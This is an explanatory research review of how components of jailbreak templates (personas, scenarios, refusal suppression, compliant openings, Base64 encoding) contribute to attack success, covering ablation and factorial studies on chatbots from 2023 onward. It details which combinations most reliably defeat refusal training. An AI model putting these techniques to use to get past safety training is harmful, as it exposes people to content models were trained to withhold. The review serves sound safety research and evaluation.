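# Which components of jailbreak templates drive attack success

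## Jailbreak templates, their parts, and how an effect is assigned to a part

A jailbreak template is reusable text that a person wraps around a request so that a language model will answer something it would otherwise refuse. Most templates are ordinary prose that assigns the model a role, sets a scene, cites an authority or gives rules for the answer, and a typical one does several of these at once. If a template with a role, a story and a strict output format succeeds, any one of the three could be responsible, or the success could depend on a combination. Researchers have been studying the parts of such templates since 2023, partly because a developer who trains a model to resist the wrong part gains little.

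### How a chat model learns to refuse

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on requests paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. To teach refusal, they include harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training set with about 5 percent refusals is often enough to get safe answers to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

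Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to people's preferences between answers, and then adjust the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) points out that optimising strongly for this score can move the chat model's answers away from what people value.

Both stages teach the model which requests to refuse through examples rather than a definition of harm, and what it learns can be shallow. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces needless refusals to linguistic cues that appeared alongside refusals in the training data. Some of these cues are harmless in themselves, but the model refuses harmless requests that contain them. Relying on cues can also lead to too few refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah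 and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question in neutral wording but refused a request for the same information when the wording hinted at bad intent.

For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues based the reward on the content of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the request. They score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiply the two scores. An unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however useful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can get a substantial reward. Models trained this way often give answers that fall between a refusal and the help the user asked for, which makes jailbreaks harder to measure.

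Two explanations from 2023 still frame the debate over why wrappers defeat such training. The first, competing objectives, is that a jailbreak puts a model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalization, is that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover.

### Templates, optimised strings and prompt injection

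Some jailbreaks have no readable wrapper. A program can try changes to a string of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and keep those that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The result often looks like gibberish. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how the attacker finds a prompt from how the prompt packages the request. The attacker can write a single prompt, sample many, or revise repeatedly based on the target's replies. The prompt can place the request in a narrative, a role or a formal structure such as code, reword it, or disguise it in a way that the model has to undo. A template is a kind of packaging, while optimisation is a way of finding prompts and can produce readable templates as well as gibberish. Readability matters for component studies because a researcher can cut a prose wrapper into segments with recognisable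 functions, whereas a meaningless string has no obvious place to cut.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though many people use the terms interchangeably, a practice Willison (2024) objected to. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training to get content that the model learned to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides instructions that the model ought to trust, either from an application or from its user. For example, making a translation tool write computer code is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. If someone gets forbidden content from a model with no application around it, that is only a jailbreak, since there is no instruction to override. Many attacks are both. Usage remains unsettled, and OWASP, which publishes software security guidance,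 classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

Research on prompt injection, like research on jailbreaks, divides attacks into parts. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, proposes seven components by analogy with conventional software exploits. Five belong to the text: a carrier (innocent-looking content around the instruction), concealment, a context-break that ends the trusted task, privilege escalation, and the payload, which states what the attacker wants. The other two, the delivery vector and the return channel, describe how the text reaches the model and how results get back to the attacker. McHugh labels each fragment by its function, not its wording, and one fragment may have several functions. A direct jailbreak needs only the payload and the kind of privilege escalation that defeats refusal training. The components are too coarse for studying templates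 because personas, role-play and emotional pressure all fall into the same category. The model is also purely descriptive, and McHugh leaves the link between components and success rates to future work.

### What the parts do

As a harmless example, suppose a bakery has trained a chat model never to give out its gingerbread recipe, and a customer wants it. (If the bakery had only written the rule into its application's instructions, the customer's text would be a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak.) A wrapper with every common component might look like this:

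| Component | Function | In the gingerbread wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Tells the model who it is, or who is asking | The model is the bakery's retired head baker |
| Scenario framing | Places the request in a story, exercise or hypothetical case | The baker is teaching an apprentice in a radio play |
| Authority claim | Offers somebody's standing as a reason to comply | The bakery's owner has approved the script |
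| Response instructions | Set the task, rules and form of the answer | The baker's speech is a numbered list with quantities |
| Refusal suppression | Forbids the usual wording of a refusal | The baker never apologises or declines |
| Compliant opening | Demands that the answer begin with words of agreement | The speech starts with a cheerful "of course" |
| Encoding | Changes the form of the request and keeps its meaning | The word "gingerbread" appears backwards |

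Refusal suppression and the compliant opening are special cases of response instructions, and some studies do not separate them. For example, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) divides a wrapper into a persona, a scenario and a suffix that combines the task, the rules and the output instructions.

Other boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, with role-play and fiction in one, pretended administrator modes in another, and appeals to authority in a third alongside other kinds of persuasion. Damianakis and Psounis use six classes and settle the hard cases by rule. They treat a role given to the model, or a fictional world, as part of the situation in which the model acts. A role the human claims, a real-world purpose, or an argument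 that the model ought not to refuse counts as a reason to comply. A plain ban on refusing counts as a constraint on the form of the response. Two papers may therefore classify the same sentence differently. For example, a customer's claim to be the owner's daughter is a persona under one scheme and an authority claim under the other.

### What counts as success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge labels the jailbreak successful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, or another model. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and found ASR in 66 of them. ASR did not mean the same thing in all of these papers, since some evaluators count any answer that is not a refusal and others count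 only output that could plausibly cause harm.

A response can contain no refusal phrase and still be harmless, as one of Wan and colleagues' examples shows. A model given a jailbreak prompt to write fake news produces a joke headline about a pizza-powered car and adds that the story is false. Because the response contains no refusal phrase, a check against a list of such phrases counts the attack as a success. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether the model did what the request asked and whether the output could do damage.

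Refusal and harm can also occur together. ASB, a benchmark for models that use software tools, counts an attack as successful once the model calls a harmful tool. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model also refused in words in 5 to 28 percent of those successes.

Chowdhury and colleagues therefore use three labels. Harmful compliance is concrete assistance that advances a harmful aim, even if it is partial or follows a disclaimer. A refusal declines the request and provides nothing harmful. The third label covers everything else, including safe discussion, empty answers and fragments. The share of responses in this third category varies with the intervention. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) illustrates this for attacks that write the first words of the model's answer. At full strength, the non-refusals were overwhelmingly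 coherent harmful help. In one weaker condition, where the experimenters partly restored the model's internal representation of harm, the extra non-refusals were mostly harmless deflections. So a component can lower the refusal rate without producing much that an attacker could use, and counting only refusals will overstate its contribution to attack success.

### Adding a part, removing a part

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ components in a template, and let $v(S)$ be the ASR when the wrapper contains only the components in the subset $S$. The bare request scores $v(\varnothing)$ and the full template $v(N)$. The marginal effect of component $i$ in the context $S$ is

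$$\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

The two experiments that need the fewest runs each measure a component's effect in a single context. One adds the component to the bare request, which gives $\Delta_i(\varnothing)$ and shows whether the component can do anything by itself. The other, the classic ablation, removes it from the full template, which gives $\Delta_i(N \setminus \{i\})$ and shows whether the template needs it. *InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, calls these "leave-one-in" and "leave-one-out". Because models refuse some requests much more readily than others, it helps in both experiments to compare answers to the same request with and without the component and then average the differences, as Chowdhury and colleagues do.

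There is no reason for the two results to agree. The interaction between components $i$ and $j$ is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The same quantity equals $\Delta_i(S \cup \{j\}) - \Delta_i(S)$, or how much the presence of $j$ changes the effect of $i$. In a template with only two components and $S$ empty, it equals the removal result minus the addition result.

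Suppose the retired baker and the radio play together raise the ASR by $T$. If either one is enough to produce the full increase, each shows an effect of $T$ when added to the bare request and an effect of zero when removed from the pair. An experimenter who only removes parts will conclude that neither matters. If the increase requires both, each has no effect when added alone, and removing either one eliminates the whole increase. The two removal effects then add up to $2T$, twice the actual increase.

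Redundancy of the first kind is hard to avoid with strong templates, because an ASR cannot exceed 100 percent. Once a wrapper succeeds on nearly every request, adding another part can barely raise the ASR. *ModelLens* (2026) reports an example of redundancy from outside jailbreaking. In a system that predicts which AI model suits a task, the model's name and its description each contributed a good deal alone but much less together. Leave-one-out scores had hidden this overlap.

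### Every combination, and the Shapley value

A factorial design tests every subset of components, so researchers don't have to choose one context in which to measure a component's effect. Three components give eight versions of the prompt, from the bare request to the full template, and each component's effect can be measured in four contexts. Each additional component doubles the number of versions. Chowdhury and colleagues used this design, keeping the request the same throughout and leaving the wording and order of the remaining segments unchanged.

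Twelve marginal effects are awkward to report, and the Shapley value, a concept from game theory, condenses them to one number per component. Imagine adding the components one at a time in every possible order, and recording each time how much the ASR moves when component $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of those movements:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

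The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$. These are the orders in which components are added to the set; their positions in the prompt stay fixed. With three components, the bare request and the template missing only $i$ each get a weight of one third, and the two contexts with one other component get one sixth each. The values of all components sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the total effect of the template.

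Because Shapley values are averages, they can hide how parts interact. The baker and the radio play each receive $T/2$ whether they are redundant (an interaction of $-T$) or useless apart (an interaction of $+T$). For this reason, *Adaptive Prompting* (2025), a study of prompts for detecting social bias, computes interactions between pairs of prompting techniques alongside the Shapley values. The credit assigned also depends on what $v$ measures. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) assigns Shapley-style credit to whole attacks according to how much each helps a developer make a model safer, so attacks with a high ASR do not necessarily receive the most credit.

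Regression is another way to summarise a factorial experiment. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, code each component as a variable $x_i$ that is 1 when the component is present and 0 when it is absent, and fit a model that with pairwise interactions has the form

$$v(S) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j.$$

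With this coding and the interaction terms included, $\beta_i$ estimates the effect of adding a component to the bare request, though it is easily mistaken for the component's average effect. The framework also handles components that cannot appear together, such as two alternative personas, whereas the standard Shapley formula needs adjusting for them.

Interactions are harder to estimate than single effects. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 subsets of five components that developers add to AI agents, including planning, memory and tool use. On one question-answering task, a regression without interactions predicted held-out combinations better than one with all ten pairwise terms, which fitted the noise. But in 18 of the 20 largest departures from diminishing returns, a component's effect changed from harmful to helpful depending on which other components were present.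 Adding up single effects can therefore predict well across all combinations and still be wrong about a particular one, though some of those reversals may be due to chance because each combination was tested on 100 questions.

### What else changes when a segment goes

All these formulas treat a component as either present or absent. But a component is a stretch of text, so deleting it also shortens the prompt, removes particular words and moves the request closer to the beginning. In the wrappers of Chowdhury and colleagues, the scenario segment includes the quotation marks around the request, so removing the scenario also removes the marks. They therefore attribute each measured effect to the segment as a whole. Their first, simpler comparison of bare and wrapped requests also varied the system message for the Llama and Qwen models, since the bare prompts carried a standard one and the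 wrapped prompts did not. The factorial experiment held the system message constant.

A matched control addresses some of this. The experimenter replaces the component with neutral text of similar length, position and layout, and checks whether the effect disappears. Liu used a length-matched control and found that longer prompts did not explain the interference between components. Lauziere and colleagues included a lone underscore among their possible instructions to test the effect of a token with no relevant meaning. Paraphrases also help, because if several wordings of the radio play produce the same effect, the cause is more plausibly the fiction than one particular phrase.

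As a control for the request, Chowdhury and colleagues paired every harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, and tested both in all eight versions of the wrapper. The benign requests show whether the model still gives useful answers inside the wrapper, which matters because a prompt can also reduce harmful compliance merely by confusing the model.

### Learning from prompts that already exist

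Instead of building prompts, researchers can collect existing ones, label their components and test statistically which components are associated with success. This takes little effort and covers prompts that attackers actually write. But attackers choose which components to combine, so some rarely appear alone. Among 4,663 templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled from public prompt-injection benchmarks, 391 constrained the form of the response, and only three of those had no other component. Data like these contain almost no evidence about the effect of such constraints on their own.

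Selection also makes it harder to assign an effect to a part. Only about 2 percent of the distinct entries in two public injection competitions achieved their goal, so a collection of templates that people thought worth sharing can leave out most of the failures. Giarrusso and colleagues kept the failures, recording 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model. But the students chose their own techniques across nine tasks, so a technique they favoured on an easy task will look strong. A regression can adjust for the task, the length of the prompt and the other components, but only if the dataset includes them.

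## The first ablations, on the chatbots of 2023 and 2024

The first experiments to test the components of jailbreaks separately used chatbots that their developers have since replaced, so the success rates are out of date. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the two explanations that researchers still argue over, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. It also tested some components against altered versions of the same text, which most studies of the time did not do.

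### Two explanations and what they predict

Under competing objectives, a chat model's safety training can conflict with what it has learned about following instructions and continuing text plausibly. A prompt can make refusing go against both. Wei and colleagues built two jailbreak components on this principle.

They argue that the compliant opening works in two steps. The model first follows the instruction to begin with particular words, because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusals of harmless instructions. A refusal then becomes improbable, because writers who have just cheerfully agreed rarely then decline in the text the model learned from.

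Refusal suppression relies more on instruction-following. The prompt lists rules that ban apologies, disclaimers and common refusal words. Following these rules makes the words that normally begin a refusal less likely, so the model is more likely to start answering. Once it has started, it is more likely to continue than to switch abruptly to a refusal.

Mismatched generalization arises because a model's initial training covers a far wider range of data than its safety training. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. If a model has learned Base64 from web data but has only seen refusals of requests in ordinary language, it may answer an encoded request that it would refuse in English. The hypothesis also predicts that attacks will succeed when they ask for unusual output formats or bury the request among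 unrelated tasks, and that an encoding will fail on a model too weak to read it.

The two hypotheses make overlapping predictions. Wei and colleagues classify style rules under competing objectives, since a model told not to use long words cannot easily produce its formal refusals. But they classify requests for answers in JSON, a data format, under mismatched generalization. If a format instruction succeeds, either hypothesis could explain the result.

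### Thirty versions of 32 requests

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from the two companies' red-teaming. This made the test demanding, because the companies had used such examples in safety training. They sent each model up to 30 versions of each request, including the bare request, with output randomness turned off. They labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic of the request, or unclear. They did not grade answers for quality or accuracy, so an answer labelled harmful could still be of little use to an attacker.

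The table gives the number of requests, out of 32, that received a harmful answer.

| Version of the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compliant opening | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Opening changed to "Hello!" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal suppression | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Refusal rules inverted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base64 for request and answer | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Base64 for request only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
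| Base64 for answer only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Compliant opening, refusal suppression and Base64 | 18 | 21 | 0 |
| The same with style rules | 22 | 27 | 1 |
| The same with style rules, website content and formatting | 30 | 26 | 1 |

### The harmless opening and the inverted rules

The second and fourth rows each show the effect of adding one component to the bare request, and the row below each shows its ablation. In one ablation, Wei and colleagues kept the instruction to begin with fixed words but changed those words to a plain greeting. In the other, they kept the list of rules but reversed the rules to encourage the model to consider apologising and adding a disclaimer.

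Both changes removed most or all of the effect. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, successes fell from nine to one with the greeting and from nine to none with the inverted rules. The effect therefore depends on what the instructions say, not just on the presence of an instruction about the first words or a numbered list of rules around the request. Inverting the rules gave stronger evidence of this than deleting them would have, because the list kept its place and form.

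The GPT-4 result for the compliant opening is less certain than the usual accounts suggest. The compliant opening succeeded on seven requests and the greeting on two. Even if both of the greeting's successes were among the seven, only five requests changed, and five changes in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 16 if the wording made no difference. Refusal suppression on GPT-4, with eight successes against none, is much harder to attribute to chance. On Claude v1.3 the compliant opening had no effect, so replacing it with a greeting could not lower the success rate.

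Neither altered version is a neutral control. The compliant opening was a long, theatrical sentence that combined agreement with a villain's laugh and a show of indifference to rules. "Hello!" removes the agreement, but it is also shorter and lacks the hint of a persona, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The inverted rules do more than remove the ban on refusing, because they invite a refusal. The bare request is a useful second comparison for refusal suppression. GPT-4 answered one bare request harmfully, so the ban on refusing added about seven harmful answers, and the inverted rules had almost no room to lower the rate further.

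The ablations also do not show why the attacks work. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the models' weights, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. A compliant opening might succeed because two training goals conflict. It might equally succeed because safety training included few answers that begin by agreeing and then refuse, a case of mismatched generalization. The results also fit later work on shallow safety alignment, the idea that safety training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer.

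### Base64 and the combinations

The Base64 rows test every combination of encoding the request and encoding the answer. On GPT-4, one request succeeded with neither encoding, three with only the request encoded, two with only the answer encoded, and eleven with both. The interaction is therefore $11 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 7$, meaning that 7 of the 32 requests depended on using the two encodings together. The same calculation gives 11 for Claude v1.3. Testing each encoding only on its own would have made both look ineffective.

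GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved as mismatched generalization predicts. It gave unclear answers to 29 of the 32 fully encoded requests because it could not read Base64. It also failed a harmless control question in Base64, which asked it to name a mythical creature. The combinations failed on it for the same reason, since they all included Base64. A low ASR on a weaker model can thus reflect an inability to understand the prompt rather than a refusal to comply.

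*Jailbroken* is best known for the success of its combinations. Wei and colleagues confirmed this on 317 further requests, which GPT-4 had written and which both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked directly. The two largest combinations obtained harmful answers to between 86 and 93 percent of them. The counts from the smaller set of 32 requests give only mixed evidence that the parts strengthen each other. On GPT-4, the bare request succeeded once, and the compliant opening, refusal suppression and Base64 separately added 6, 7 and 10 successes. If these effects simply added up, the combination would have succeeded 24 times, but it succeeded 18 times. On Claude v1.3, the sum is 17 and the combination succeeded 21 times, although the compliant opening had achieved nothing by itself. With so few requests, either gap could be noise.

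The design cannot settle the matter, because Wei and colleagues tested only five of the eight possible subsets of these three components. They never combined the compliant opening with refusal suppression in plain English. The combinations also mix components from both hypotheses, so their success is not evidence for one over the other. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) instead proposes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because safety training did not cover the combination. It therefore treats compound attacks as tests of mismatched generalization. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood".

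Role-play produced the sharpest difference between models. Wei and colleagues tested four popular role-play templates from the website Jailbreak Chat. The most effective, AIM, obtained harmful answers to 31 requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 24 from GPT-4 and none from Claude v1.3. Claude gave harmful answers to only one of the four templates, and to only three requests. (According to the paper's text, role-play never worked on Claude, but its table lists these three.) Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. The training was crude, since Claude also failed to answer the question about the mythical creature in two of the four templates. It also left Claude vulnerable to Base64.

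### How common each pattern was

Other researchers started from templates that people had shared online. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 templates from Jailbreak Chat into ten patterns, grouped into three types. Templates often fit several patterns. Of the three types, pretending, which changes the setting of the conversation, appeared in 76 templates. Privilege escalation, which claims a special mode without restrictions, appeared in 14. Attention shifting, which turns the question into another task such as translation or running a program, appeared in five. The most common pattern was character role-play, which appeared in 70.

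Several of these patterns cover two components each, and Damianakis and Psounis split them in two when translating them into their own scheme. The "research experiment" pattern, for instance, covers both a claim that the answer will serve a study, which is a reason to comply, and a scene set in a fictional laboratory, which is scenario framing.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 templates shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They grouped the templates by textual similarity and described the strategies in the 11 largest groups. The earliest group gave ChatGPT a new identity and repeated that this character had no rules to follow. A later group also told the model to ignore earlier instructions, pretend to be in developer mode and make up an answer when it had none. The templates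 tended to get longer from month to month and averaged 555 tokens over the whole period, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts.

### Why frequency does not measure effect

Nearly every successful template in such surveys contains role-play, but this does not show that role-play makes templates work, since most failed attempts use it too. Liu and colleagues combined each template with 40 questions, submitted every combination to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 five times, and judged the answers by hand. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, role-play templates account for 90 percent of the successful attempts and 88 percent of the failed ones, because they make up 90 percent of the collection.

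A component's effect is the difference in success rate between attempts that include it and otherwise similar attempts that do not. The 70 role-play templates succeeded in 87.4 percent of attempts on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the remaining eight in 85.4 percent. This two-point difference is not an estimate of the effect of role-play, because the eight templates differ from the 70 in many other ways. A quarter of the attempts were also almost certain to succeed, because they concerned political campaigning and government decisions, where the models answered without any jailbreak. Templates that simulate a jailbreak had the highest success rate, 93.5 percent, but that figure comes from only two templates.

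Patterns can become common for reasons unrelated to how well they work. Liu and colleagues suggest that pretending is widespread partly because it is easy to write, while a translation trick requires two languages. People also copy existing prompts. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 participants to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5. Most of those who rated themselves as experienced imitated known templates, sometimes down to the names of the fictional characters. The novices had fewer examples to copy and produced more varied prompts. Some of them invented a pattern that was missing from the researchers' catalogue, claiming that the answer would protect somebody from danger, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed story. In a survey of shared templates, this pattern would have been rare or absent.

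The collections also leave out failures. Yu and colleagues discarded templates with negative votes before analysing the remaining 448. Of these, 218 asked the model to simulate another AI or a special mode of itself, 141 used role-play, and 37 combined several strategies. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, the five categories of template had success rates between 20 and 29 percent, with the highest rate for templates that combined strategies. Yu and colleagues counted any answer short of an outright denial as a success, a much looser standard than Wei and colleagues used.

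Jailbreak templates are also often long, but it is hard to tell whether length helps them succeed. Yu and colleagues found that longer templates succeeded more often, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.26 depending on the statistic. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16, which could easily be due to chance. The two results are compatible because Shen and colleagues' estimate comes from only 55 templates. Neither study separates a template's length from its number of components.

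### Taking collected templates apart

To measure how features affect success, not just how often they appear, Yu and colleagues took the most successful template in their collection, AIM, and changed one feature at a time. They replaced the characters' names with ordinary ones, reduced or removed the words that describe the model's persona as amoral, and shortened or removed both the statements that it never refuses and the demand for detail. They tested the variants only on misinformation requests.

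Removing either the amoral persona or the statements against refusing cut the success rate by almost half. Shorter versions of both kept more of the effect, which suggests that repetition helps. The names mattered least. Removing the demand for detail barely changed how often the model complied but lowered a second score, which recorded the most detailed answer among five attempts at each request. A component can therefore affect how harmful an answer is without affecting whether the model gives one, and an ASR based on refusals would not measure that effect.

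These effects come from removing parts of one strong template, which limits what they can show. If removing either of two parts cuts the success rate by almost half, the parts may contribute separately or depend on each other. The parts also overlap in the text. Several sentences both describe the persona as amoral and promise an answer, so deleting the words for amorality also weakens those promises.

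Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, built a tool for running ablations on any jailbreak template. It uses GPT-4 to assign each sentence to one of eight component types, including the scene, the persona's character, the task, the output format and a list of forbidden phrases. The user can then delete a component, rephrase it or switch it for one of another type, and the tool sends the new versions to the target model and grades the answers. Deleting a component tests whether the template needs it, but can leave incoherent text. Rephrasing keeps the meaning, so it tests whether the exact words matter. Switching puts other material in the same place, which partly controls for the gap that a deletion leaves.

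In the paper's case study, one security researcher used the tool to test role-play templates on GPT-3.5. Deleting or switching the description of the persona's character reduced success much more than changing any other component, and a few other templates gave similar results. This weakly supports the finding of Yu and colleagues about the amoral persona. Feng and colleagues give no effect sizes, and the persona description often takes up much of such a template, so removing it removes the most text. GPT-4's labels also contain errors. It assigned about 80 percent of sentences to the right component type and graded about 80 percent of answers correctly, or 90 percent after experts added criteria for particular questions.

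### What later models and training have made obsolete

Shen and colleagues ran 55 jailbreak templates on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. Average success was 68.5 percent on the March version, 67.1 percent on the June version and 10.3 percent on the November version. Success without any template stayed at about 41 percent. This figure was high because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often gave. OpenAI had evidently changed how the model responded to the templates but not how it handled the requests themselves. The November version even refused simple arithmetic when the researchers put it inside templates that had stopped working.

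A defence of this kind reveals little about components, because it can respond to familiar wording. Adding typing errors to a tenth of the words raised the success of the best template on the November version from 48 to 86 percent. The fall from 68.5 to 10.3 percent therefore shows only that the model had become sensitive to particular texts that used personas or refusal suppression, not that these components had stopped working. Developers have since had better training data, including large public datasets that pair jailbreak prompts with harmless prompts of the same form, so that the form alone no longer predicts a refusal.

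Rankings of components from this period are also dated. They already differed between models released weeks apart, as AIM's results on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 show. Refusal suppression in its original form forbids stock refusal phrases, so it is suited to models whose main defence is to refuse in those phrases. The training that OpenAI described for GPT-5 rewards safe content instead, and a model that can leave out the dangerous detail has less need of those phrases. Tests on current models are needed to show whether the underlying components still work.

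Wei and colleagues expected encodings to become a bigger problem as models improved. GPT-4 gave unclear answers to 20 of 32 requests in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and they suggested that GPT-5 might read it reliably. Unless safety training kept pace, each new encoding a model learned to read would give attackers another way to write a request.

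## Persona, scenario and response instructions tested in every combination

The early ablations changed one part of a template at a time, so they could not measure how much each part's effect depends on the others. Chowdhury and colleagues built all eight combinations of a persona, a scenario and a suffix of response instructions, and tested them on four open models. They then edited the models' activations to find where in the computation these components take effect.

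### Four professional wrappers

The models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. All four are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public test sets.

Each of the four wrappers imitates a kind of security document: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a red-team exercise, or a historical case study. The persona gives the model a job and an assignment, the scenario places the request within the situation the document describes, and a suffix of response instructions follows the request. All four personas are respectable professionals, so the results may not hold for villainous personas. Each suffix also combines several instructions, so their separate effects can't be determined from this experiment.

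Chowdhury and colleagues also wrote harmless counterparts to the harmful requests. These matter little for the success rates below, but the internal measurements depend on them. In the bakery example, the counterpart to a request for the secret gingerbread recipe might be a request for the shortbread recipe that the bakery prints on its packets.

In a preliminary comparison, models refused an average of 41.0 to 99.4 percent of bare requests, depending on the model and test set, but 0 to 10.4 percent of requests in complete wrappers. The historical wrapper was the weakest on the three smaller models, which still refused 13 to 21 percent of the requests inside it. Qwen3 refused no wrapped requests. The system message changed too in this comparison, but that cannot explain most of the drop, because the refusal rate on Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 also fell from 78.0 to 4.4 percent in the factorial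 experiment.

### The eight versions

The factorial experiment used 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. The table gives the percentage of answers with each label, averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both test sets and all four wrappers.

| Components around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
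| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Suffix | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

No component raised harmful compliance much by itself. Compared with the bare request, the persona added 3.7 points, the scenario 5.4 and the suffix 12.5. But any two together brought harmful compliance above 50 percent.

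The persona and scenario pair and the scenario and suffix pair have almost the same refusal rate, 23.6 and 23.7 percent, but their harmful compliance differs by 15 points. Counting only refusals would miss this difference. Without the suffix, a quarter of all answers neither refused nor gave harmful help. The suffix specifies the content and form of the answer, which probably turns some vague answers into usable ones.

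The averages also combine two rather different test sets. Compared with using no wrapper, the complete wrapper raised harmful compliance across all four models from 1.5 to 91.4 percent on AdvBench, but only from 25.7 to 74.8 percent on HarmBench.

### Working out an interaction

With Qwen3 included, Chowdhury and colleagues report three effects on harmful compliance and two interactions. They computed the intervals by resampling the requests while keeping the models and wrappers fixed, so the intervals do not indicate how a fifth wrapper would perform.

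| Comparison | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario added to suffix | +38.4 | 36.8 to 40.1 |
| Suffix added to scenario | +53.7 | 51.9 to 55.4 |
| Persona added to both | +12.4 | 10.8 to 14.0 |
| Scenario–suffix interaction without persona | +35.0 | 32.9 to 37.0 |
| Scenario–suffix interaction with persona | −9.2 | −11.4 to −6.9 |

These figures are enough to recover the effect of each component alone. Write $s$ for the scenario, $u$ for the suffix and $v$ for the rate of harmful compliance. Without the persona, the interaction is

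$$I_{su} = [v(su) - v(u)] - [v(s) - v(\varnothing)] = 35.0.$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding the scenario to the suffix, 38.4 points, so the scenario alone adds $38.4 - 35.0 = 3.4$ points. By the same reasoning, the suffix alone adds $53.7 - 35.0 = 18.7$ points. Together they add $18.7 + 38.4 = 57.1$ points. Adding the scenario first gives the same total, $3.4 + 53.7$.

With two components there are only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two effects:

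$$\phi_s = \frac{3.4 + 38.4}{2} = 20.9, \qquad \phi_u = \frac{18.7 + 53.7}{2} = 36.2.$$

They sum to 57.1 points, as they should. Adding the persona's 12.4 points gives 69.5 for the whole wrapper. This matches the difference between the separately published rates for bare and fully wrapped requests, which average 13.6 and 83.1 percent over the four models.

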